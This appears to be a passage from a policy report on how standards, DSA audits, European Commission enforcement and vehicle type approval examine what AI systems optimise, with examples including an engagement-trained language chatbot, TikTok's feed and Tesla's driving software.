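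A team using ISO/IEC 42005 for the Spanish chatbot could naturally record the switch under the system's purpose or the development of its model. The standard has separate sections for benefits and harms and for failures and misuse, which helps because a chatbot that keeps people talking has neither failed nor been misused. But no heading names the objective. ISO/IEC 42005 is also only guidance, so a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following that guidance.

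The other companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, is for certifiers. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, so that their auditors are competent to assess AI management. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, explains that the new certification market needed specific criteria for certifiers' staff. Companies had been able to seek certification for about a year and a half before these criteria appeared. Tom Quinn reported on the technology site Digit that BSI wanted to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. BSI also sells certification, so it stands to gain if customers avoid such vendors, though customers would gain too.

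An auditor who understood reward signals would make some difference in the chatbot case. They might see that minutes are a poor proxy for learning, and could ask why the company did not treat the switch as significant. But auditors have to report against requirements, and using a poor proxy does not breach any of them.

### Whose risk the company assesses

The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 partly supports the European Commission's objection that the standard's concept of risk does not match the AI Act's. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad. The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and its policy should reflect how much risk it is willing to pursue or retain. The AI Act, by contrast, requires a provider to deal with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of how much risk it is willing to take.

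The two assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as risks to the company, and a note allows companies to use definitions of risk from safety standards. But the company itself decides how much harm is too much. If the Spanish chatbot company decides that an extra half-hour a day is acceptable for a learner of fourteen, it has applied its criteria correctly, although the guidance says it should take account of children's particular need for protection.

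CEN, the European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without modification on 13 March 2026, according to the published European edition. National standards bodies across Europe must therefore adopt the text, but the approval does not make ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

### Certifying the system

Some schemes assess the AI system more directly. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs a programme called CertifAIEd, which has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy in AI products and services. The IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* sets out the top level of the transparency criteria, with more detailed levels beneath, and assessors can adapt them to a particular sector. The IEEE states that the document is not a consensus standard.

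The specification lists six "drivers" that support transparency and three "inhibitors" that undermine it. Some still concern the organisation, such as its governance and good faith, while others concern the system and its users. One driver is confidence in how the whole system behaves, which developers might gain by simulating hypothetical situations in advance. Another is whether users understand the AI element well enough to make decisions about using it, and whether they have suitable alternatives.

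The first inhibitor is the most relevant to optimisation. It covers technologies that make their spillover effects on others look small, whether by design or by omission, and any attempt to deceive or manipulate people. An assessor of the Spanish chatbot could ask here whether the gossip is meant to help people practise or to stop them leaving. This question is about the product, but it is hard to answer properly without knowing that the company trained the chatbot to increase minutes of use.

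Even so, none of the nine factors mentions the objective. The company could argue that learners enjoy gossip and are free to close the app, so the assessor would have to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation. The IEEE scheme gives an assessor better reasons to ask about the objective than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

### Means, ends and collective harm

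In *AI Certification: Advancing Ethical Practice by Reducing Information Asymmetries*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) draw on management research to describe two ways certification fails. In "symbol-substance decoupling", a company is certified without meeting the criteria. In "means-ends decoupling", the company meets the criteria, but this does not achieve what the scheme's designers wanted. They attribute the second failure to criteria that ignore local circumstances, solve one problem while creating another, or are too rigid to let people find a better solution.

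The Spanish chatbot could show either failure. If a team knowingly recorded the switch as routine retraining when it was more than that, the company's certificate would misdescribe how the company worked. The team that assessed the switch and had the risk signed off is an example of means being separated from ends, since it followed the process and people still got a chatbot that wastes their time. The cause here is that ISO/IEC 42001's criteria do not cover the decision that did the damage, rather than that the standard is rigid, since it is very flexible.

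Cihon and colleagues report encouraging evidence for process standards from other fields. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. There is similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series on quality. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect the kind of company that seeks a certificate. Other studies in the same review found that firms with higher revenues tend to adopt certification more substantively because they can afford to.

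The evidence also may not carry over to AI objectives. Pollution is usually a by-product, which a factory can often reduce while making the same goods. But the chatbot company may earn its money from the time users spend, so a process that questioned this objective would be questioning the business and would probably meet more resistance.

Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that impact assessments, audits and certification focus on harm to individuals at the point of use and miss harm to groups and societies earlier in the supply chain. Their main examples are mining, badly paid data labelling and the energy used in training. They sort harms by stage and by whether they fall on individuals, groups or whole societies.

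ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess the consequences of their AI systems for societies, and its guidance mentions greenhouse gases and the environmental impact of making hardware. It also has a control on suppliers, though the guidance says nothing specific about mines or the pay of people who label data. The text of the standard does not show how well companies do this work.

The argument about collective harm also applies to objectives, although Thomas and colleagues do not apply it that way. If the switch to minutes takes ten minutes a day from each of two million learners, an assessor who interviewed one of them would find nothing worth reporting, even though together they lose more than 330,000 hours a day. A societal impact assessment is the right place to add up this loss, but the company has to think of doing so, and it decides which outsiders see the result.

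The best reply to both criticisms is that process controls make later scrutiny possible. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for facts about a product, such as how a company developed it, that outsiders cannot discover without inside information. A training objective is usually one. Without a management system, the switch to minutes might be recorded only as a changed line in a configuration file. With one, a regulator or court investigating the chatbot two years later could have a dated proposal, an assessment and the name of the manager who accepted the risk.

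This reply seems right, but it depends on the company recording the change and an outsider being entitled to read the record. ISO/IEC 42001 guarantees neither. It does require companies to determine what customers and other interested parties need and which of those needs their management system will address. The guidance counts contract terms among customers' expectations, so a school that buys the Spanish chatbot could use its contract to require the company to report any change to the reward signal. If the company accepted the term and brought it into its management system, an auditor would then have a stated requirement to check.

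## Independent audits of social media feeds under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X. The companies that run them must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the law, and must publish the auditor's report.

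The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company obeyed the law during the period under review, but does not issue a certificate, and a platform with a negative opinion can go on operating as before. Even so, these audits are the closest available test of whether outside assessors examine what a system optimises, because the DSA refers to recommender systems by name, auditors must have the expertise to audit algorithms, and platforms must give them all relevant data.

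### What platforms and auditors must do

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in plain language the main parameters of each recommender system and any options users have to change them |
| 34 | Assess the serious risks that the service creates, every year and before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
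| 37 | Undergo the yearly audit and respond to the auditor's recommendations |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user |

Article 27 comes closest to requiring platforms to state a feed's objective. They must disclose the criteria that matter most in choosing what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform might write that it considers likes and comments, and gives comments more importance because they show stronger interest. Article 27 does not require any figures, so the platform could give the same explanation whether a comment counted twice as much as a like or fifty times as much.

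Article 34 covers a platform's effects, including harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental wellbeing, and requires the platform to consider how the design of its recommender systems influences these risks. Article 35 lists testing and adapting those systems among the possible remedies. A platform that left its ranking system out of an Article 34 assessment would plainly breach the DSA. A conscientious operator of the example feed would therefore ask whether a comment weight of 5 promotes quarrels, but neither article would require it to test this by running the feed with a weight of 1.

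The European Commission set detailed rules for the audits in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. As Daniel Holznagel explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, auditors must analyse whether the platform assessed its risks diligently and whether its measures against them are reasonable, proportionate and effective. They must also draw conclusions from data and documents about the platform's algorithmic systems. They have to test those systems only if this leaves them with "reasonable doubts".

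This trigger lets an easily satisfied auditor avoid testing. But Holznagel points out that it only sets a minimum, so auditors may test whenever they like, and that under the rules, outside evidence such as regulators' reports is expected to raise doubts. Researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have produced plenty of such evidence about large feeds. It is hard to see how an auditor who had read any of it could have no reasonable doubts about how well a platform had assessed its own recommender system.

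### What the first auditors checked

Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. The large accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the audits, according to John Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an analysis from the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory.

Some auditors examined code when assessing compliance with Article 27. EY, for example, inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender systems and determined that the main parameters matched those in YouTube's public description. Neither the AI Act's internal control nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires an outsider to compare a statement about ranking with the system itself, as EY did.

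Peter Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025) compares the methods that auditors used on different platforms. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a user changed the settings, and found that the change had an effect. Pinterest's auditor used documentation and code to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the main parameters. Snap's auditor sampled recommender systems and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies. The Facebook audit appears to have been mostly desk work. X's auditor planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to carry them out.

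The value of these checks depends on what the platforms disclosed. TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals", and YouTube and X left the term undefined. Chapman could not tell from the reports whether auditors had considered the weights when they judged which criteria were most significant. If a platform states that its feed uses viewing time and likes, an auditor can confirm from the code that it uses both, but the public will still not know whether the feed mainly optimises for viewing time.

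An audit can also fail to test whether a platform fulfils a rule's purpose. Article 38 entitles users to the option of a feed without profiling, and campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep to that option after users chose it. EY's audits did not treat this as a problem. Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what Article 38 requires beyond offering the option. In the Facebook audit, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion, adding definitions of vague terms from Meta, Facebook's owner, where Meta had any. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation.

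Auditors were even more cautious about the risk assessments. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, but its report does not make clear whether EY questioned them. Albert read all nineteen reports and found that auditors mainly checked that a process existed, that the platform had linked each risk to a measure against it, and that the paperwork was in order.

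The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each advised the company to clarify when a new feature needs its own risk assessment before launch. None of them proposed a threshold for what counts as a "critical impact". The example feed's operator could therefore follow this advice by writing a policy under which raising the comment weight never counts as a critical impact.

### No assurance on the algorithms

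For its report on YouTube, EY examined the algorithmic systems only as far as needed to gather evidence of compliance, and gave no opinion or assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring". It explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may carry the biases of the people who program them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn include similar statements.

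Holznagel calls this disclaimer a white flag, since an auditor who has no opinion on a recommender system's design can hardly have audited the risks that arise from it. But EY may only have meant that a finding of compliance does not guarantee that the ranking software works properly. Accountants routinely state what an opinion does not cover, and EY did inspect some of the code.

Even on the milder reading, a positive opinion is not a judgement on what YouTube's feed optimises. EY's explanation is also strange, because the fact that algorithms may be biased or fail to work as intended is a reason to test them.

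### Withheld opinions and X's change of auditor

The European Commission was investigating several platforms when their first audits took place. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duties to assess and reduce risks (Articles 34 and 35). KPMG gave none on those two duties for TikTok. In total, auditors withheld opinions on both articles for four services: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

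The auditors were following a position paper from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert believes auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The fear is understandable, but the argument could apply to any audit, since somebody else may always hold relevant evidence. Auditors normally state what their own evidence supports. EY acknowledged that Meta had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a provision under investigation, though the Commission had not formally objected to the practice as of Albert's December 2025 analysis.

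X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, by contrast gave opinions on X's duties to manage systemic risks, even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over those duties. Its opinions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) were negative, and no other auditor gave a negative opinion on either article. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but could not produce it.

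FTI also criticised how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, and FTI expected it to also consider that leaving the posts up might increase risk. Of the criticisms commentators have reported from the first round of audits, this comes closest to addressing what X's system is built to optimise, because it concerns a ranking decision and the trade-off behind it. But it is still a criticism of a gap in X's risk assessment. Without the tests it had planned, FTI could not establish how X's ranking affected users.

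X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these articles. It cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Platforms may reject recommendations if they explain why. X then hired BDO for the second round of audits, published in late November 2025. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating X. Of the nineteen providers, only X and AliExpress changed auditor.

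Changing auditors is legal, and other EU audit rules require it periodically to keep auditors independent. In this case, though, the change replaced a negative opinion on X's risk management with no opinion. Auditors could conclude that a negative opinion may lose them a client.

The auditors' best defence is that the DSA sets no benchmark for how much risk to mental health or elections is too much, and an accounting firm paid by the platform seems a poor choice to set one. The delegated regulation adds to the confusion about the auditors' role, because it has them base their criteria partly on benchmarks that the platform supplies, and most of the regulation's detail concerns how the platform assessed its risks. Holznagel accepts that the rules are ambiguous, but replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's interpretation of it.

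Both sides have a point, but much of what the public would want to know about a feed is factual, and an auditor with access to the code and data can report it without interpreting the law. For example, the auditor could report how much weight the ranking gives to viewing time compared with a user's request to see less of something, or how the feed changed when the company last adjusted those weights.

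### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, and in 2026 it made three sets of preliminary findings about how their feeds hold users' attention. Preliminary findings are allegations, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission decides whether the company has broken the law.

The first set, on 6 February, concerned TikTok. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender system could harm users' wellbeing, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the service's basic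 design and to adapt the recommender system, without saying how. In Chris Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said the company would challenge them by every available means.

The findings on Meta, issued on 10 July, covered the same features of Facebook and Instagram. One complaint in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) is that Meta ignored the risk that people would use the apps too much, or compulsively, because of how it optimised reels, stories and similar formats. The Commission was also more specific about the remedy this time, and wanted a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system. Meta replied that the findings did not account for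 what it had already done to protect teenagers. In a statement quoted in Kelvin Chan's *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive* (2026), it pointed to its Teen Accounts, which let parents block access to Instagram at night and limit daily use to 15 minutes.

The third set, on 6 November, covered how TikTok ranks its main feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more and more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission alleges that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor took effective measures against it.

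The Commission alleges that pressing TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something, according to the press release as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Suppose a woman recovering from an eating disorder presses the button on a video about weight loss, then watches another to the end. If the Commission is right, the algorithm gives more weight to her viewing than to her pressing the button. The allegation concerns the relative weight of two parameters, which is the kind of information Article 27 was supposed to make public.

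The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

EU officials told Alexander Martin (2026), for *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. An inspector who examined the videos one at a time would have passed them all, just as they would have passed the two posts in the example feed. One official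 said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

So the Commission examined how an objective affected the feed. The auditors had the access to do this but did not. The Commission's public summaries do not mention any trial of the feed without viewing time, so they offer evidence that the present design does harm but little evidence that the proposed one would do less. Likes and "not interested" clicks are much rarer than views, so a feed that relied on them might respond more slowly to what a person wants. The officials also keep their specific test methods secret, which is a sensible way to stop platforms from gaming them but prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests.

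Others question the legal basis of the Meta findings. The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the DSA neither defines nor prohibits "addictive design". It calls the demand on Meta "a direct challenge to the key purpose of a recommender system", which it sees as engaging users with relevant content. It also argues that advertisers and small businesses that rely on these platforms would suffer. The summary of Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) likewise calls the legal basis contestable, and suggests the findings make more sense as strategy and symbolism.

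The point about definitions seems weak, because Article 34 covers harm to mental wellbeing from a service's design, whatever that design is called. It is harder to say how far the Commission may prescribe a particular remedy. Article 35 requires effective measures but lets the platform choose them, so TikTok could argue that it may keep using viewing time if it can break up rabbit holes in some other way. To support that argument, it would need evidence of how the alternatives perform.

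A confirmed breach can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The trade publication PPC Land notes that DSA fines have so far been well below that limit, at €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the online shop Temu in May 2026. X was fined for breaking transparency rules. When the Commission imposed that fine, the investigation into how X manages systemic risks was still open after two years.

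KPMG withheld an opinion on these duties in its first report on TikTok, published at the end of 2024, more than a year before the Commission's first findings on them. A positive opinion would have embarrassed KPMG, as the auditors feared, but a negative one could have warned users and regulators early.

### Tests with simulated accounts

Researchers who lack the Commission's powers can still study a feed by creating simulated accounts, or sock puppets. A researcher or a program operates each account according to fixed rules and records what the platform shows it.

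A researcher could test whether viewing time shapes a feed by opening pairs of accounts with the same age, country and type of phone. On the first account in each pair, the researcher watches every dieting video to the end and skips the rest. On the second, the researcher watches every video for the same short time. Neither account is used to like, comment or follow. Feeds vary by chance, so the test needs many pairs. If dieting videos consistently fill the first feed but not the second, viewing time must have caused the difference. To test the "not interested" button, the researcher could press it on half of the diet-watching accounts and see how long the effect lasts.

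For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International studied TikTok using automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five to six hours, almost half the videos TikTok showed these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share it showed accounts without this interest.

Such a test shows which behaviour the feed responds to, how fast and how strongly, but it cannot identify the feed's objective. A feed built to maximise viewing time would send the first account more dieting videos, and so would a feed built to maximise satisfaction that used viewing time as a proxy. An auditor with access to the training code could distinguish the two in an afternoon, but a researcher outside the company might never be able to.

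Simulated accounts also behave differently from people. A program that watches every dieting video to the end never gets bored or worried, so the feed may take it further into such content than it would take most users. Because a program cannot be harmed, researchers need other evidence to connect what the feed shows with what happens to people who watch it. A platform might also detect automated accounts and treat them differently.

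*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) suggests making DSA audits more concrete by starting from a risk scenario, a specific account of how a platform's design could harm a particular group. Auditors would then choose measurements that could confirm or refute it. For example, "risks to mental health" is too vague to test, but an auditor can check whether a 14-year-old who lingers on dieting videos will see mostly such videos within a week, using simulated accounts outside the company or its own records inside. The method finds only the harms that somebody thought to look for, but it would make it harder for an auditor to approve a risk assessment just because the paperwork was complete.

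### Experiments that change the ranking

With simulated accounts, researchers can vary the user but not the ranking. To learn what effect a ranking objective has, they have to vary the ranking and compare the results.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's engagement-ranked feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected the top tweets from 806 users' engagement-ranked feeds and the tweets each user would have seen in a chronological feed, then asked the users about both sets. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those in the engagement-ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political tweets selected by the engagement ranking.

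The researchers then ranked the tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced the anger and hostility but also tended to favour posts that agreed with the user's own politics. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, but this result suggests that even a better proxy for what people want can have side effects its designers would dislike.

Changing what people see in their feeds does not always change what they think. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give a random group of users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy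 content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge.

This null result is good evidence that switching one person's feed for three months does little to change their politics. It is weaker evidence about the objective's effect on society, because everyone else kept the usual feed and people went on writing posts for it. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the study did not use Meta's normal ranking as its comparison.

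Two later experiments on X did find effects on attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Feelings towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer such posts and colder when they saw more. The effect is small, but so was the intervention. The researchers did not need X's permission to run the experiment.

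Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The researchers found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists and that users kept following them after it was turned off, which likely explains the difference. An auditor who only turned the ranking off and looked for a change could miss this feedback loop.

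All four studies concern politics, so they provide little evidence on whether feeds harm teenagers' mental health. But they show that outsiders can measure the effects of a ranking objective, that effects on what people see can be large, and that effects on attitudes are usually smaller and depend on the experiment's design.

Platforms run their own trials. According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes, TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. US senators have demanded answers from the company because the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. Such trials can show how a ranking change affects real users, and DSA auditors are entitled to all relevant data. Yet Chapman found that the first audits of recommender systems hardly discussed the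 platforms' own data.

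## Safety approval of automated driving

The AI Act leaves the approval of AI in cars to vehicle law, which is much older and has detailed technical rules. Vehicle regulators have an advantage over auditors of social media feeds because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and police and insurers already count them.

### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The standards do not explicitly address driverless systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after vehicles are on the road, through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls.

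*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that the states fill this gap unevenly. Georgia and North Carolina require little of driverless operators beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require reports after deployment and a plan for dealing with the police. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit before deployment.

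Europe uses type approval, in which a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission set the rules for driverless vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which has since been amended. The original text covers vehicles that operate in a set area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users is no higher than with a comparable vehicle driven by a human.

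The manufacturer's file on an automated driving system (ADS) must include an outline of the software architecture, the criteria for acceptable risk, the choice of test scenarios, and the results with their uncertainty. It must also give the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". This is the entry closest to a statement of the system's objective, but it is vaguer than the AI Act's requirement to record what a system is designed to optimise for.

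### Malfunctions, hazards without malfunction, and safety cases

Developers of automated vehicles use several safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as brakes that engage by themselves on a motorway. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in situations where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. The rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be.

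ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A working camera may fail to pick out a cyclist against a low sun. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, then improve the system or restrict where it can drive. They also test for triggers that nobody has thought of. The European Commission's regulation also separates these hazards from those caused by faults, dealing with the first under operational safety and the second under functional safety.

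UL 4600, a US standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, such as "the car gives way to pedestrians at crossings", and supports each with evidence from simulations, tests and road data. An independent assessor looks for gaps. The standard lists topics the argument must address but sets no maximum crash rate.

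A company could follow all of these standards without writing down what its driving software minimises. Leaving this out would be hardest under UL 4600, because a good assessor would want to know when and why the car takes a faster path instead of a safer one.

### The UN regulation

The safety case is also central to the first global rules for driverless vehicles. A United Nations forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as their effective date. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the binding version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted and take effect when a six-month objection period ends, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

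A parallel text covers countries that do not use type approval, such as the US. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national rules, but can decline if it explains why in writing.

The manufacturer must submit a safety case and have its safety management system audited. Assessors also use track and road tests. Test environments, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Once its vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor and report on them.

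The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, whose explanation appears in the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft has no single performance threshold.

The safety benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers have some freedom to interpret it. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer would explain how it determined that level of safety. It could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess the system's behaviour directly.

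### How a car weighs delay against risk

Many driving systems choose a path by generating several candidates, predicting what would happen on each, and taking the one with the lowest cost. A simple cost function might be:

cost = seconds lost + discomfort + (risk weight × chance of a collision)

Suppose a car approaches an empty junction with a stop sign. It can stop fully or roll through slowly. The figures below are invented, and the collision chance is in units of one in ten million.

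| Option | Seconds lost | Discomfort | Chance of a collision | Cost with risk weight 1 | Cost with risk weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Slow roll | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 11.5 |

The car rolls through the stop sign with a risk weight of 1 and stops with a weight of 5. A weight of 1 means the designers would accept an extra one-in-ten-million chance of a collision to save one second. Designers can also add a constraint that the car must always stop at stop signs, whatever the weights.

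Newer systems learn much of their driving from examples. Tesla describes its own as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data", according to Electrek (2026). A system that imitates people may have no line of code that assigns a value to a second of travel time. How it weighs time against safety then depends on whose driving the developer includes and which results the developer rewards. Many human drivers roll through stop signs, for example, and a system trained on their driving may learn to do the same.

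### Tesla's rolling stops

On 20 October 2020, Tesla updated the test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to let some cars roll through stop signs. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla later filed with NHTSA, describes the update. The driver had to enable the feature in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also needed sufficient visibility and must have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

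Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the feature worked only in a profile called "Assertive" and appeared to break state laws. According to CarExpert, the same profile kept a smaller gap to the car in front and changed lanes more often. So Tesla was letting drivers choose how to balance progress against caution.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, then agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature with a software update. In the report, Tesla estimated that 100 per cent of those cars had the defect, which makes sense because the defect was a feature working as designed. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

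An ISO 26262 analysis would have found no malfunction, because there was none. An ISO 21448 analysis could have found a hazard, because the conditions for rolling instead of stopping covered only people the car had detected, while a full stop also gives some protection to a cyclist the cameras have missed. A developer could still have judged that risk acceptable at 5 miles per hour.

NHTSA got the feature removed without having to examine a cost function, which is an argument for regulating behaviour directly. But the feature had been in use for fifteen months by then, and the recall dealt with only one result of the trade-off. A year later Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software. Fortune (2023) lists faults that include failing to stop completely at some junctions and not always obeying speed limits.

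### The European approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's US software now has a "Mad Max" profile that sometimes drives far above the speed limit, Andrei Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, states that the US and European versions are not comparable. In April 2026, RDW became the first EU authority to approve the system, as driver assistance that a human must supervise. Electrek reports that testing covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and 4,500 track scenarios, and that the documentation covered over 400 requirements.

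According to Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, RDW also compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas without it, and its own experts re-ran Tesla's statistics. Neither the AI Act's internal control nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires such a comparison. It is good evidence about whether the system as a whole makes driving more dangerous, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting.

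According to Popa (2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*), Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. Lambert (2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*) reports that emails obtained by Reuters show Tesla also pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill.

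The main dispute became a setting in the approved version that let drivers choose a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit, or 75 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at that setting would carry 2.25 times as much into a collision as it would at the limit. In October the German transport ministry backed EU-wide approval with a cap of 10 per cent, conceding that slightly exceeding the limit can smooth traffic. At 10 per cent over, the car carries 1.21 times the energy.

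Germany had thus put a number on how much speeding to accept for the sake of traffic flow. The DSA's auditors have avoided any such judgement about feeds. On 3 November RDW approved the lower cap and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Later that month RDW added a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres per hour, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026).

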